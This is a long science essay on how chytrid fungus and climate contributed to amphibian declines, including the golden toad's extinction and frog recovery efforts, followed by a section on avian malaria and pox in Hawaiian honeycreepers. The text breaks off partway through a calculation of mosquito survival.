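Rediscovery rarely means a species is doing well. The Jambato harlequin toad once lived across much of the Ecuadorian Andes, and in 1981 a biologist counted up to 50 per square metre on the slopes of the Antisana volcano. *Path for recovery* describes the toad in its last known locality, a single valley.

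These finds lower the number of extinctions but not the number of declines, because a rediscovered species usually moves from the 90 presumed extinct to the group that has fallen by more than 90%, and the total stays at 501. The harlequin frogs also offer a rough check on IUCN's default of 0.70. Between 25% and 37% have been rediscovered, so 63% to 75% are still missing, a range that includes the default. The true share of extinct species could be lower, since searches continue and some of the missing frogs live in places that are hard to reach. Harlequin frogs are also brightly coloured and active by day, which makes them easier to find than brown frogs in the leaf litter, so more of the missing species in drabber groups could still be alive.

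### Contributing cause, main cause and sole cause

A reasonable central estimate is that chytrid fungus contributed to the extinction of 90 amphibian species. Further rediscoveries would lower that number, and losses of undescribed species would raise it. There is good evidence that the fungus contributed to the decline of several hundred species. The 2023 assessment attributes 281 deteriorations before 2004 alone mainly to disease, and species in which the fungus played a smaller part would add to that number. The exact figure of 501 declines is less certain, and even by the original grading, about 58 of them rest on expert opinion.

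It is harder to show that the fungus was the main cause, because that means comparing it with every other threat to the species. Assessors evidently believe it was the main cause of most of the recent disappearances. This is plausible, because an epidemic at El Copé removed 40% of the known species from a protected forest within a few years. For an individual species, though, the claim is often an informed judgement based on where it lived, when it vanished and what happened to neighbouring species. Only a small minority of species have before-and-after sampling or post-mortems like those biologists carried out on the sharp-snouted day frog.

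Nobody has published a credible count of species for which the fungus was the sole cause, and it may not be possible to make one. Researchers would have to rule out every other threat across a species' whole range, usually decades after the species disappeared. Most of the affected species were also vulnerable for other reasons. Scheele and colleagues found that declines were less severe in species with large ranges, perhaps because some populations lived where conditions did not suit the fungus. They add that extinction is easier to confirm in a small range, which could explain part of the pattern. Weather may also have helped the disease. Craig Hilton-Taylor, who heads the IUCN's Red List unit, said of the harlequin frogs that climate change "seems to be helping the spread of the fungus", according to The Tico Times' *Climate change spurring frog extinctions* (2021). If that is right, the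 fungus could be the main cause of an extinction that would not have happened in a different climate.

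## Did climate change or the fungus kill the golden toad?

The golden toad of Costa Rica is the best-known species whose extinction biologists have blamed on both the chytrid fungus and the climate. It lived only in about four square kilometres of cloud forest above Monteverde, and it disappeared within two years of a severe drought. The fungus most likely killed the toads, though the drought may have contributed. The evidence that global warming played a part is much weaker.

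### The crash of 1987–88

Golden toads spent about 95% of their time in hiding and came out for a few days each year to breed in temporary pools. *Amphibian Declines and Climate Disturbance* (Pounds and Crump, 1994) reports that more than 1,500 gathered at Brillante, the main known breeding site, in April and May 1987. One toad appeared there in 1988 and one in 1989, while a few others gathered four to five kilometres away. The last sighting was of a male on 15 May 1989.

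Half the amphibian species at Monteverde, including the local harlequin frog, disappeared at around the same time, according to *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis infection in amphibians predates first known epizootic in Costa Rica* (2019). Sightings of the harlequin frog and the golden toad both fell by about 99% in one year. Far more than 1% of adult toads normally survive from one year to the next, so a failed breeding season could not explain the crash, and something must have killed the adults.

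The weather was an obvious possible cause. El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific off South America, had brought Monteverde an exceptional drought. Pounds and Crump split 20 years of rainfall records into four seasons per year and found that 1986–87 was the only year with abnormally little rain in all four. Streams fed by groundwater fell to record lows. The toads bred during a brief cold, wet spell in April 1987, but the pools then dried out and almost all the eggs and tadpoles died.

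The drought also changed how the harlequin frogs used their habitat. In March 1987 Pounds and Crump counted 403 of them along 200 metres of stream, 4.4 times as many as they expected for the season. Either the population had grown or the frogs had left drying crevices and crowded onto the remaining wet rocks. During an earlier drought, most of the visible frogs were male because females were more likely to hide in crevices. In March 1987 only 29% were male, which suggests that the females had left the crevices and joined the males on the wet rocks. By June 1988 no frogs remained on that stretch.

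Pounds and Crump doubted that the animals had simply dried out, because harlequin frogs also vanished from the wetter Caribbean side of the mountains, and red-eyed leaf frogs came to breed when the rains returned in 1987 but disappeared soon afterwards. They proposed alternatives, including pesticides concentrated in the mist and the climate-linked epidemic hypothesis, in which warm, dry weather weakens or crowds amphibians and so helps a parasite to spread. They thought a parasite was unlikely to become so lethal without some other factor. But they were writing four years before the discovery of Bd, and a pathogen new to the region would not have needed another factor to be that lethal.

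### The case for warming

In 1999 Pounds and two colleagues reported that droughts at Monteverde were becoming longer and nights warmer. They linked the loss of the frogs to a decline in mist. Moist trade winds cool as they rise up the mountain, until cloud forms. If warming lowers the relative humidity of the air, the air must rise further before cloud forms, and mist reaches the forest less often.

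In *Widespread amphibian extinctions from epidemic disease driven by global warming*, Pounds, Bustamante and colleagues (2006) extended the argument to harlequin frogs across Central and South America. They estimated that 67% of the roughly 110 species had disappeared. By then biologists knew about Bd, which made the link to warming puzzling. The fungus grows best between 17 and 25 °C, dies at 30 °C and seemed most dangerous in cool, moist places, so warm years should have helped the frogs.

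They proposed that warming affects days and nights differently. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which can produce more cloud. Cloud keeps the ground warm at night and shades it by day. Highland nights are often too cold for Bd, and sunlit moss or leaf litter can become too hot, so both changes would bring temperatures closer to those at which the fungus grows best. At Monteverde, the daily minimum temperature was indeed rising while the maximum fell.

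To test the link with warm years, Pounds and colleagues looked at air temperature across the tropics in the year before each missing species was last seen. Of the 29 missing species with the best records, 83% were last seen just after a relatively warm year. When less well-documented species were included, the figure was 78% of 68. The team then generated 10,000 random patterns and found that chance alone produced results this extreme less than 0.2% of the time. They concluded with more than 99% confidence that large-scale warming was a key factor. Pounds said at the time that disease was killing the frogs, but climate change was triggering it.

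That confidence was too high, because the test makes a coincidence unlikely but can't show that warm years caused the losses. The tropics were warming throughout the period, so any threat spreading in those years would also tend to strike in warm ones. The ecologist Jason Rohr and colleagues criticised the correlation in 2008, and *Linking Global Climate and Temperature Variability to Widespread Amphibian Declines*, a later study, calls the proposed link "tenuous" for this reason. A better test removes the long-term trends first, then checks whether losses still rise and fall with the temperature from year to year.

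### A spreading wave

Lips, Diffendorfer and colleagues (2008) proposed in *Riding the Wave* that the threat spreading in those years was Bd itself. If people had introduced the fungus at a few points and it had then moved along the mountain chains, places further from those points should have lost their frogs later.

The first objection was to the dates. The year when someone last saw a frog species may be long after its population collapsed, or may only reflect when biologists last visited. One Ecuadorian harlequin frog species declined in 1980, but a single individual turned up in 2002, so its "last year observed" was 22 years too late for tracing an epidemic. Where the year of decline and the last year observed differed, the average gap was 11 years, but the 2006 argument depended on a lag of exactly one year.

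Lips and colleagues then added random errors to the last-seen dates and recalculated the correlation with temperature, originally 0.65. With typical errors of only two years, 1.4% of 10,000 trials gave a correlation that strong. Random errors weaken real relationships too, so this doesn't prove the original correlation false. But a one-year lag should be nearly undetectable in dates that are often wrong by a decade, so a strong correlation probably came from something else, such as the shared upward trend.

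To test for a wave, the researchers plotted distance from the presumed starting point against the year of decline. In Central America, time accounted for 97% of the variation in distance, and the front moved at about 21 kilometres a year. In South America, time accounted for only 40% to 49% of the variation in three of the four proposed waves. The fourth, in Venezuela, was statistically significant only when they left out one species. They also had some freedom in choosing where each wave began. The South American waves are therefore plausible, but the evidence is much stronger for the Central American wave, which is the relevant one for Monteverde.

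In 1994 Pounds and Crump noted that a harlequin frog and a toad still seemed to be thriving at Las Tablas, on the fungus's route near the border with Panama, and suggested that local topography might have protected them from the unusual weather. Biologists reported declines there and at Fortuna in Panama between 1993 and 1997, according to *Spread of Amphibian Chytrid Fungus across Lowland Populations of Túngara Frogs*. The spread of the fungus explains this delay better than a shared climatic trigger does.

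The two sides also disagreed about altitude. Pounds and colleagues found that losses peaked between 1,000 and 2,400 metres, which fitted their idea that the highest sites were still too cold for Bd. Lips and colleagues attributed this peak to the use of last-seen dates and a cut-off in 1998. When they counted declines instead, every species found above 1,000 metres had declined. La Marca's *Catastrophic population declines and extinctions*, the source of the harlequin frog data, had already reported that all species restricted to those heights had declined, though only 75% had disappeared. A species can decline without disappearing, so the new count weakens the case for a peak in extinctions but does not rule one out.

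### Tree rings and museum specimens

The climate scientists Kevin Anchukaitis and Michael Evans looked for the drying trend in the trees at Monteverde. Tropical trees often lack clear growth rings, but in the dry season they take up water with more oxygen-18, a heavy form of oxygen, so their wood holds a chemical record of wet and dry periods. The scientists sampled nearly 30 old trees and could extract a climate record from two, according to Columbia Climate School's *El Niño and a Pathogen Killed Costa Rican Toad, Study Finds* (2010). They found dry spells after El Niño events but no long-term drying trend. The forest was at its driest in a century after the 1986–87 El Niño, but still within the range of natural variation. Anchukaitis said that El Niño had triggered the extinction.

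Pounds replied that the trees could not record day-to day changes, whereas his own 40 years of rain and mist measurements showed that the forest was drying. Both could be right, because total rainfall at Monteverde has risen slightly in the past 50 years but has become more erratic. Pounds counted about 25 dry days a year in the 1970s and about 115 a year in the decade before 2022, according to *Lost golden toad heralds climate's massive extinction threat* (MacNamara, 2022). Much of that change may have come after the toads disappeared, though. In 1994 Pounds and Crump had found no significant fall in annual rainfall or average stream flow, only lower flows in one river each May. The tree study reconstructed moisture, so it did not test the 2006 claim about warmer nights.

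Museum specimens could show whether Bd was already at Monteverde before the crash. Lips and colleagues examined skin from 64 frogs of 18 species collected there between 1979 and 1984. None was infected, so the true infection rate was probably below 5.6%. Another researcher swabbed 15 preserved golden toads and also found no Bd (*Preserved Specimens of the Extinct Golden Toad of Monteverde* (2013)). The three most recent were collected in April 1982, five years before the crash, so they cannot show what happened in 1987. The sample was also small. If 10% of toads had carried Bd, all 15 would still have tested negative about 21% of the time.

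Cheng, Rovito and colleagues (2011) found more direct evidence of the fungus's arrival. In *Coincident mass extirpation of neotropical amphibians*, they tested specimens from several sites for Bd's DNA and traced the fungus from southern Mexico in the early 1970s to western Guatemala in the 1980s and 1990s, and to Monteverde by 1987. This puts the fungus in the area when the golden toad population crashed, although it does not show that any golden toad was infected.

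The history of Bd elsewhere in Costa Rica seems more complicated. The 2019 study *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis infection in amphibians predates first known epizootic in Costa Rica* reports infected specimens from before the declines of the 1980s, followed by a threefold rise in the infection rate. Bd may have arrived early and spread slowly, or arrived several times and died out. An older, less harmful lineage may also have lived in the country before a deadlier one replaced or interbred with it.

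Negative results are weak evidence because preservatives can make Bd harder to detect. Doherty-Bone, Perkins and Cunningham (2025), in *The challenge of using museum specimens*, tested 860 preserved African amphibians and found no Bd. At the 2.7% infection rate that Weldon and colleagues found in African clawed frogs, about 23 should have tested positive, though other species may have lower rates.

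### Drought and disease together

In the combined account, Bd reached Monteverde at about the time of the drought. Amphibians crowded into the few wet places left, so each infected animal could pass the fungus to more neighbours than usual. The harlequin frog count of March 1987 is good evidence for this crowding. The evidence is weaker for golden toads because they gathered at their pools to breed every year, even without a drought.

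Drought alone is an unlikely cause. Harlequin frogs at Monteverde were still common after the 1982–83 El Niño, the strongest of the century to that point. The comparison is imperfect because the 1986–87 drought was more severe locally, but it is consistent with something new having arrived by 1987.

Disease alone could have been enough to wipe out the golden toad. In *Witnessing extinction in real time*, Lips describes finding dozens of dead and dying frogs in Panama from December 1996, when the weather was "perfect for frogs" and the habitat was intact. Johnson (2006) reports that infection and decline in the El Copé epidemic were worst around water during the breeding season, so ordinary breeding may crowd frogs enough for an epidemic. Drought could still have made the Monteverde epidemic faster or more complete, and for a species confined to four square kilometres, a few more survivors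 might have meant a decline rather than extinction.

The most useful evidence would be Bd sequences from Monteverde specimens collected between 1982 and 1988. If the same deadly lineage had been living there harmlessly for years, something like the drought must have triggered the epidemic. If it first appeared in 1986 or 1987, its arrival would be enough to explain the epidemic. Comparing many sites would also help. If drought matters, epidemics that begin in dry years should kill a larger share of a given species than those that begin in wet years.

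Rohr's later work on harlequin frogs still linked their losses to El Niño after removing the shared trend over time, apparently because larger swings in temperature weaken amphibians' defences. Pounds and colleagues had found no significant link with sea temperatures in the El Niño region. The newer result supports a role for weather, but it relies on the same uncertain dates, and a link with El Niño is not by itself evidence of global warming.

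### Views since 2020

The dispute has narrowed but continues. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, concluded that climate change "likely contributed" to the golden toad's extinction, according to IntelliNews' *IPCC releases dire sixth climate update in run-up to COP30*. Pounds told MacNamara that he and his colleagues had suspected climate change of "loading the dice" for outbreaks. MacNamara's article goes further, calling the toad the first species for which researchers identified climate change as a key driver of extinction.

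Research on amphibians gives more weight to disease than to climate change. In the 2023 global assessment, chytridiomycosis far outranked climate change as the main driver of declines between 1980 and 2004. *Rapid Emergence of an Amphibian Pathogen Coincided With Historic Amphibian Declines*, by Jervis, Sullivan and colleagues, also links the timing of the declines to the fungus's emergence. Climate change could still have contributed to the golden toad's extinction even if disease was the main cause, but nobody has shown that the toad would have survived the fungus in a cooler or wetter decade.

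## Can frog populations recover after an epidemic?

The golden toad never returned, and most of the other species that chytrid fungus has reduced show no sign of recovery. A 2019 study by Scheele and colleagues counted 501 declining species, a figure other researchers dispute. Recent trends were known for 292 of the surviving species, and 60 of these (about 20%) showed early signs of recovery, usually a small increase in a single population. The study linked Bd to continuing declines in 197 species.

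The worst-hit species were the least likely to recover. An otherwise average species that had lost more than 90% of its numbers had an estimated chance of recovery below one in ten. Large frogs, nocturnal frogs and those living at high altitude also recovered less often, as did species that had declined recently, though these may need more time.

### A fungus as deadly as before

An epidemic can subside because the pathogen becomes milder or its hosts become better defended. Voyles, Woodhams and colleagues (2018), in *Shifts in disease dynamics in a tropical amphibian assemblage*, tested both possibilities at El Copé and two other sites in Panama, where epidemics had struck between 2004 and 2007. They looked for 12 streamside species that the disease had made extremely rare or apparently wiped out locally, and found nine of them. Bd was still present but infected a smaller share of frogs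 than during the epidemics.

The team revived frozen samples of the fungus from 2004 and from 2012–13 and compared them under identical conditions. The old and new samples grew equally fast, produced similar numbers of spores and did similar damage to frog immune cells. Frog skin secretions slowed them equally. The researchers then gave harlequin frogs equal doses of three old and three new samples. Every frog became infected and died within 48 days, whichever sample it had received. The genomes of the samples showed no consistent change between the two periods.

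This is good evidence that the fungus had not become much milder. The harlequin frog experiment could have missed a small difference, because when every animal dies, the groups can differ only in when the animals die and how severe their infections are. But neither differed, and a second experiment with green tree frogs gave the same result.

The frogs were harder to test because live frogs from 2004 could not be frozen and then infected ten years later. The team compared skin secretions collected from six species before the fungus arrived with secretions collected after the epidemics. The later secretions were better at stopping Bd from growing. Secretions from wild harlequin frogs also worked better than those from a captive colony whose founders were taken from the wild before the fungus arrived.

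The secretions are weaker evidence than the fungus samples. The early and late secretion samples came from different places, and captive frogs eat different food than wild ones and may carry different skin bacteria. The wild frogs might also have produced stronger secretions in response to infection, without any inherited change. *Genomic Signatures of Endemic Pathogen Exposure in a Declining Amphibian* compares Panamanian harlequin frogs' genes from before and after Bd arrived. It found no clear shift at the genes researchers had suspected of giving resistance, but did identify other candidate genes.

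### The Sierra Nevada frogs

The Sierra Nevada yellow-legged frog (*Rana sierrae*) has made the best-documented recovery. It was once the most common amphibian in California's high Sierra but has disappeared from more than 90% of its range. The decline began in the late 1800s, when people started stocking fishless lakes with trout, and Bd made it worse from the mid-1900s.

Knapp, Fellers and colleagues (2016), in *Large-scale recovery of an endangered amphibian despite ongoing exposure to multiple stressors*, analysed more than 7,000 surveys from 20 years in Yosemite National Park. The frog's numbers rose sevenfold, or about 11% a year, even though Bd was still there. Only part of this growth was recovery from disease, because trout had also vanished from many lakes after stocking stopped. But in laboratory trials, Yosemite frogs were less susceptible to the disease than frogs from populations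 Bd had never reached, according to SF State's *Biologists find first evidence frogs can recover from deadly fungus*.

Recovering frog populations often cannot spread into empty habitat because mountains and trout-filled lakes block their way. Knapp, Wilber and colleagues therefore moved adults from three recovering populations to 12 sites in Yosemite that had no frogs (*Reintroduction of resistant frogs facilitates landscape-scale recovery*, 2024). They made 24 transfers between 2006 and 2020, typically of about 30 frogs, and tagged each frog so they could recognise it later.

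The frogs bred at nine of the 12 sites, and some of their young survived to adulthood. In half of the 24 groups, more than 50% of the frogs survived the first year. That share was above 70% among groups moved after the researchers had learned to choose sites with good winter shelter. By contrast, releases of frogs from unexposed populations into places with Bd had consistently failed, because the frogs developed heavy infections and died.

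To estimate the populations' long-term prospects, the team built a model that follows frogs through up to three years as tadpoles and two as juveniles before adulthood. It uses rates of survival, maturation and breeding to calculate each year's numbers from the last. The main result is a yearly growth factor, λ, and a population grows if λ is above 1. If 10% of first-year juveniles survived each year, λ was between 1.07 and 1.28 at the six sites with the best adult survival. The doubling time is

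ln(2) / ln(λ),

or about ten years at the lower rate and three at the higher.

A growing population can still die out through bad luck while it is small. Starting from 40 adults, the six better populations had less than a 50% chance of extinction within 50 years if average juvenile survival was above 10%. The other six had more than a 50% chance. Knapp and colleagues describe the better six as likely to persist, but that standard is generous, because a population with a 40% chance of dying out would meet it.

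### Telling the explanations apart

A population that grows despite Bd may have evolved better defences, but it may also have survived for other reasons. Each explanation predicts something different:

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Milder fungus | Old stored samples kill more frogs than recent ones do |
| Evolved resistance | Survivors' descendants develop lighter infections than other frogs, even if they grew up without exposure |
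| Evolved tolerance | Survivors' descendants stay healthy with infections that would kill other frogs |
| Acquired immunity | Frogs that have recovered resist reinfection, but their unexposed offspring do not |
| Warm refuge | Frogs lose their protection in a cooler place |
| Higher breeding output | Adults still die early, but more young frogs replace them |
| Immigration | The new frogs' genes match those of a neighbouring population |

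Australia's armoured mist frog (*Litoria lorica*) probably survived because it had a warm refuge. It disappeared from all its known sites in the early 1990s, but biologists found a population in upland dry forest in 2008. The frogs looked healthy, although most carried Bd. *Short-Term Exposure to Warm Microhabitats Could Explain Amphibian Persistence with Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis* (Daskin, Alford and Puschendorf, 2011) suggests that sun-warmed rocks in the streams keep infections below the lethal level. A related species also lives there, although the disease had wiped it out in cool, high rainforest. If the rocks do protect these frogs, moving the frogs back to the rainforest would probably kill them.

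Moving frogs to new sites in Yosemite tested whether their protection against chytrid depended on where they lived. Their infections remained about as light after the move, so the protection seems to come largely from the frogs themselves. The new adults could not have immigrated, because there were no other populations within several kilometres.

Increased breeding can keep a frog population level even while many adults continue to die. If 80% of adults survive each year, the population needs 0.2 new adults per existing adult to stay level. If only 40% survive, it needs 0.6. A count of frogs would look the same in both cases, but researchers can measure survival by tagging adults, as Knapp and colleagues did. The high survival they found at the better sites shows that those populations did not depend on unusually heavy breeding.

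The Yosemite frogs appear to be resistant. In the three source populations, 69% to 96% of frogs carried Bd, but typical infections were 100 to 500 times lighter than the level at which researchers expect frogs to die. The frogs may also be tolerant, but Knapp and colleagues had no data on this.

It is less certain that the resistance evolved. At three sites, frogs born after the transfers survived at least as well as the ones the team had moved, as they should if resistance is inherited. But the younger frogs had grown up with the fungus and might have acquired immunity themselves. Knapp also raised the possibility that bacteria on the frogs' skin had become better at fighting the fungus (Chrobak, 2016, *Yosemite's yellow-legged frogs bounce back from near extinction*). The clearest test would be to raise the young of resistant and susceptible populations without the fungus, then infect both.

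Genetic studies give some support to evolution as an explanation for recovery. Byrne, Rothstein and colleagues (2025), in *Genomic correlates of disease recovery in natural populations of mountain yellow-legged frogs*, compared the genomes of frogs from recovering populations with those of nearby populations that had never been exposed to Bd. They found differences in several immune genes and in *RIN3*, which may help with disease defence and wound healing. The later journal version by Byrne, Rothstein and Knapp still includes *RIN3* and an immune gene, but its summary puts more emphasis on genes for skin integrity and omits two groups of immune genes mentioned in the first version. The particular genes involved therefore seem less certain than the general pattern of genetic differences. Neighbouring populations can also differ by chance, so samples from the same population before and after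 an epidemic would be stronger evidence.

### Heated shelters

Australia's green and golden bell frog prefers about 29 °C, well above the 25 °C at which Bd starts to grow poorly. Waddle, Clulow and colleagues tested whether a warm place to sit in winter could help the frogs clear infections (*Hotspot shelters stimulate frog resistance to chytridiomycosis*, 2024). They put piles of perforated bricks in small greenhouses, inside outdoor tanks that imitated the edge of a pond, and covered half the greenhouses with shade cloth. They infected half the frogs and ran the trial for 15 weeks.

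Frogs with unshaded shelters were on average 3.1 °C warmer than those with shaded shelters and had much lighter infections. According to Science News' *Tiny saunas help frogs fight off chytrid fungus*, infected frogs in both groups survived about as well as healthy ones, so even the shaded shelters seemed to help. But every tank had a shelter, so the experiment is better evidence that extra sun helps than that having a shelter does.

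Frogs that had cleared an infection were also better protected the next time. When the team exposed them to Bd again, 86% survived, compared with 22% of frogs with no previous infection (Molloy (2024), in *Hot spot 'saunas' a new lifeline for endangered frog populations*, gives both figures). Science News reports that the first group was 23 times as likely to survive. That is probably a ratio of odds, since

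(0.86 / 0.14) / (0.22 / 0.78) ≈ 22.

In ordinary terms, previously infected frogs were about four times as likely to survive.

How warm the shelters get depends heavily on the weather. Holmes, Kaiser and colleagues (2026), in *Disease Refuge or Ecological Trap*, recorded winter temperatures in shelters of the same design at two sites. In Sydney, the shelters passed 25 °C for at least an hour on 33 of 40 days. In Werribee, a cooler and apparently windier place near Melbourne, they did so on only 8 of 61 days. Slightly warm shelters could be worse than none, because they might attract frogs to temperatures at which Bd grows faster. Holmes and colleagues did not measure infections in this study, so they have shown only a risk of harm.

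Heat also has limits as a treatment. Holmes and colleagues cite an earlier trial in which Bd reappeared in four of 13 green tree frogs after four weeks at 29–34 °C. *Chytridiomycosis infection and heat compromise sperm quality in a threatened frog* reports that both heat and the infection itself can reduce sperm quality in bell frogs. If surviving males father fewer young, they contribute less to recovery than survival figures suggest.

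Researchers will learn more from two field trials than they could from the tanks. In February 2026 researchers released nearly 500 bell frogs at 15 places in Canberra, where the species had been absent for over 40 years, according to the Australian Native Plants Society Canberra Region. They had immunised the frogs against Bd and supplied the wetlands with heated shelters and small salty pools, which also hinder the fungus. The University of Canberra plans to protect later generations with the shelters and pools, without immunising them, so the most useful result will be how well the offspring survive. At Sydney Olympic Park, another team is testing immunisation by treating young frogs before releasing them, according to the NSW Government's *A leap for conservation*.

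### Captive colonies and releases

Captivity can save a species from an epidemic, but it shields the animals from natural selection for resistance. The Panama Amphibian Rescue and Conservation Project collected healthy frogs before the outbreak and learned to breed them. Roberto Ibáñez of the Smithsonian Tropical Research Institute warned in *What stops mass extinctions?* (2018) that these frogs might have weaker defences than the wild survivors. Releases of unexposed frogs in the Sierra Nevada failed, which suggests that this is a serious problem.

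Immunisation may not protect every species. In October 2026 the Panama Amphibian Rescue and Conservation Project reported that earlier exposure to Bd does not protect harlequin toads, a group that includes many of its captive animals (*Prior exposure to chytrid fungus does not protect harlequin toads*, 2026). Bell frogs do gain protection, so conservationists will have to test each species separately.

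Another approach is to release frogs where the fungus does less damage. Panama Amphibian Rescue and Conservation Project's *Climate Refuges May Be Key To Restoring Imperiled Amphibians* (2026) describes research that identified places in Panama where frogs might persist despite Bd. This could help a species without resistance return to the wild, but probably only in part of its former range. Breeders might also select frogs with resistance genes, but Anna Savage, who studies frog immunity, told Science News in *A frog's story of surviving a fungal pandemic offers hope* that researchers would first need to link the candidate genes to how the immune system works.

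Scientists have begun returning Panamanian golden frogs to the wild, where people last saw one in 2009, according to Newsroom Panama's *Scientists Return Panamanian Golden Frogs to Nature* (2026). In California, the Los Angeles Zoo has released 653 southern mountain yellow-legged frogs, a close relative of the Yosemite species, according to Space Daily (2026). The number released is a poor measure of success. Survival after a year and breeding by frogs born in the wild are better measures, but few programmes have tracked them for as long as the one in Yosemite.

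### What recovery does not restore

Most lost populations have not come back, even at the sites with the most recovery. At El Copé, only about 20% of the species that had declined were recovering. Some of these may have recolonised from lower ground, though Voyles and colleagues think this unlikely for mountain species with no lowland populations. They also measured recovery by how often surveyors detected a species, which can improve long before its numbers return to normal.

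A frog population can grow quickly and still be far below its old size. If it has fallen to 5% of its former numbers, a sevenfold increase brings it back to only 35%. Knapp said in 2016 that Yosemite's frogs were still well short of their former abundance, and that further progress would require removing fish and returning frogs to areas that no longer had any.

The disease also still kills young Yosemite frogs. They are highly susceptible just after they change from tadpoles, probably because their immune systems are poorly developed, and their deaths limit the number of new adults. Some toad populations may have partly overcome this weakness. SciTechDaily's *These Toads Are Surviving a Deadly Fungus* (2026) reports that toads in surviving populations develop a varied set of antimicrobial skin substances earlier in life.

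Most adults in Yosemite's source populations still carry Bd, so recovering frogs can infect more vulnerable species nearby. Resistance to the local fungus also may not protect frogs against another lineage.

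## How much of the loss of Hawaiian honeycreepers is due to avian malaria?

Avian malaria is very probably the main cause of the honeycreepers' current collapse on Kauaʻi. But it probably caused fewer than half of the honeycreeper extinctions since people settled Hawaii, because many species disappeared before the parasite arrived.

### Losses before malaria

A common count gives 56 honeycreeper species, of which 39 are gone and 17 survive. Totals vary because taxonomists disagree about which forms are full species. *Native Birds of Hawaiʻi*, a page from the state's Department of Land and Natural Resources, puts the original number at 59 or more.

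The conservation partnership Birds, Not Mosquitoes says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that 23 honeycreeper species have died out since mosquitoes arrived in the early 1800s. The other 16 of the 39 extinct honeycreeper species, or 41%, disappeared before Hawaii had mosquitoes to carry malaria. Hawaiʻi DLNR counts 71 lost bird species of all kinds, 48 from before Europeans arrived and 23 since Captain Cook's landing in 1778. Some of those 23 were not honeycreepers, so the partnership's figure may be too high unless it uses newer information or a looser standard for extinction.

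The earliest losses had causes other than malaria. Polynesian settlers cleared lowland forest and brought the Pacific rat, which eats eggs and chicks. Kauaʻi alone lost at least eight honeycreeper species before anyone kept good records, according to Science News' *Kauai's native forest birds are headed toward extinction*. After 1778, newcomers brought black rats, cats and grazing animals, while fires and logging destroyed more forest.

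Ships brought the southern house mosquito to Hawaiʻi in 1826, but researchers did not find malaria parasites in native birds until the late 1930s, according to *Transcriptome assembly and differential gene expression of the invasive avian malaria parasite*. The parasite had probably been there for some time by then. *The Epizootiology and Ecological Significance of Malaria in Hawaiian Land Birds* (van Riper et al., 1986) concluded that malaria probably did not become epidemic on the island of Hawaiʻi until after about 1920.

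By then the lowlands had already lost most of their honeycreepers. *Genetic structure along an elevational gradient in Hawaiian honeycreepers* reports that species that once lived from the coast to the high forests were extremely rare below 900 metres by the late 1800s, even where the forest seemed undisturbed. Collectors last recorded two honeycreepers, the Kona grosbeak and the greater koa finch, in the 1890s. Unless malaria arrived decades earlier than the evidence suggests, something else caused these losses.

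### The older disease

The most likely disease is avian pox, a virus that causes lesions on a bird's feet and around its beak and eyes. In Hawaii it spreads mainly through the same mosquito as malaria. *Immunogenetics and Resistance to Avian Malaria in Hawaiian Honeycreepers* (Jarvi, Atkinson and Fleischer, 2001) reports that naturalists in the 1890s described sick and dead forest birds with large pox-like tumours.

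*A historical Hawaiian Avipoxvirus genome reconstructed from an 1898 museum specimen* confirms that avipoxvirus was present in Hawaii by the late 1800s. A search of existing DNA data from 440 Hawaiian bird specimens found traces of the virus in seven samples, all from the toe pads of museum skins. An ʻamakihi, a small greenish honeycreeper, collected in 1898 yielded a nearly complete virus genome. One of the virus's genes was identical to that of a strain from an ʻamakihi sampled in 1998, so the strain seems to have persisted for a century. A Hawaiian crow collected in 1887 is the earliest genetically confirmed case. The viruses from both birds closely resembled canarypox, which suggests that introduced songbirds brought the disease, rather than poultry as researchers had assumed.

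We can't tell from these specimens how many birds pox killed. Hawaiian birds today often recover from it, so a bird with lesions was not necessarily dying. But today's birds descend from survivors of the early outbreaks, and earlier birds may have been more vulnerable. The researchers suggest comparing healed and unhealed lesions in old specimens, which could indicate how often birds recovered. MacPhee and Greenwood point out that nobody observed the epidemics that supposedly followed the mosquito's arrival in the early nineteenth century. The naturalists' reports are better evidence for pox deaths in the 1890s than for any earlier epidemic.

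### How researchers implicated malaria

Richard Warner proposed in 1968 that introduced diseases caused the losses in the lowlands, and his experiments showed that surviving honeycreepers were highly susceptible to malaria and pox. This susceptibility does not prove that an epidemic had occurred, however. About 12 years later, van Riper, van Riper and colleagues wrote in *Investigation of Avian Malaria in Hawai'i's National Parks* that no study had conclusively shown that disease caused the losses.

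Van Riper and colleagues (1986) took blood from birds at 16 sites on the island of Hawaiʻi, from sea level to the tree line. They also infected six bird species with malaria in the laboratory and studied where and when the mosquitoes were active. They concluded that malaria had become a major limit on the numbers and range of native birds.

Later experiments measured how differently native and introduced species respond to infection. Neddermeyer and colleagues cite the death rates for the native birds in this table, and Jarvi and colleagues list the results for the introduced birds.

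| Bird | Origin | Deaths after infection |
|---|---|---|
| ʻIʻiwi | Native | 90% |
| Hawaiʻi ʻamakihi | Native | 65% |
| ʻApapane | Native | 62.5% |
| Red-billed leiothrix | Introduced | 0 of 5 |
| Warbling white-eye | Introduced | 0 of 5 |
| Nutmeg mannikin | Introduced | 0 of 7 |

None of the 17 introduced birds tested died, but their true death rate may not be zero. If it were 16%, a sample of 17 would still contain no deaths about 5% of the time (0.84¹⁷ ≈ 0.05). The comparison is also imperfect because the leiothrixes and white-eyes were injected with infected blood, while each native bird received a single mosquito bite. These problems are far too small to explain the difference in death rates.

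The experiments fit the pattern in the wild, where most surviving honeycreepers live only in high forests that are too cold for the mosquito and the parasite. Forest clearance cannot explain why they are missing from intact lowland forest, and rats and cats are a poor explanation because they live in the high forests too. But avian pox could produce the same pattern, because the same mosquito carries it. Pox may have emptied much of the lowlands, with malaria later preventing most species from returning. *Avian malaria in Hawaiian forest birds* (2015) describes the evidence for malaria's part in past extinctions as ample but circumstantial. That still seems right for species that disappeared before anyone could test them.

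### Cold forests as refuges

A mosquito that bites an infected bird cannot pass on malaria until the parasite has multiplied in the mosquito's gut and spread to its salivary glands. This development slows drastically below 21 °C, so in a cold forest most mosquitoes die before they become infectious.

In experiments reported in *Variation in pathogen load and the pathogen load–infectiousness relationship* (2026), researchers let 820 mosquitoes feed on infected canaries and then kept them at one of four temperatures. At 28 °C, the parasite had spread beyond the gut in about 39% of mosquitoes after eight days. At 20 °C, it had done so in only 29% after 18 days.

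Mosquitoes of this kind live for about ten days on average in the wild. If they have the same chance of dying every day, the share still alive after t days is e^(−t/10). Multiplying this by the share with a widespread infection gives

28 °C, day 8: e^(−0.8) × 0.39 = 18%

20 °C, day 18: e^(−1.8) × 0.29 = 5%.

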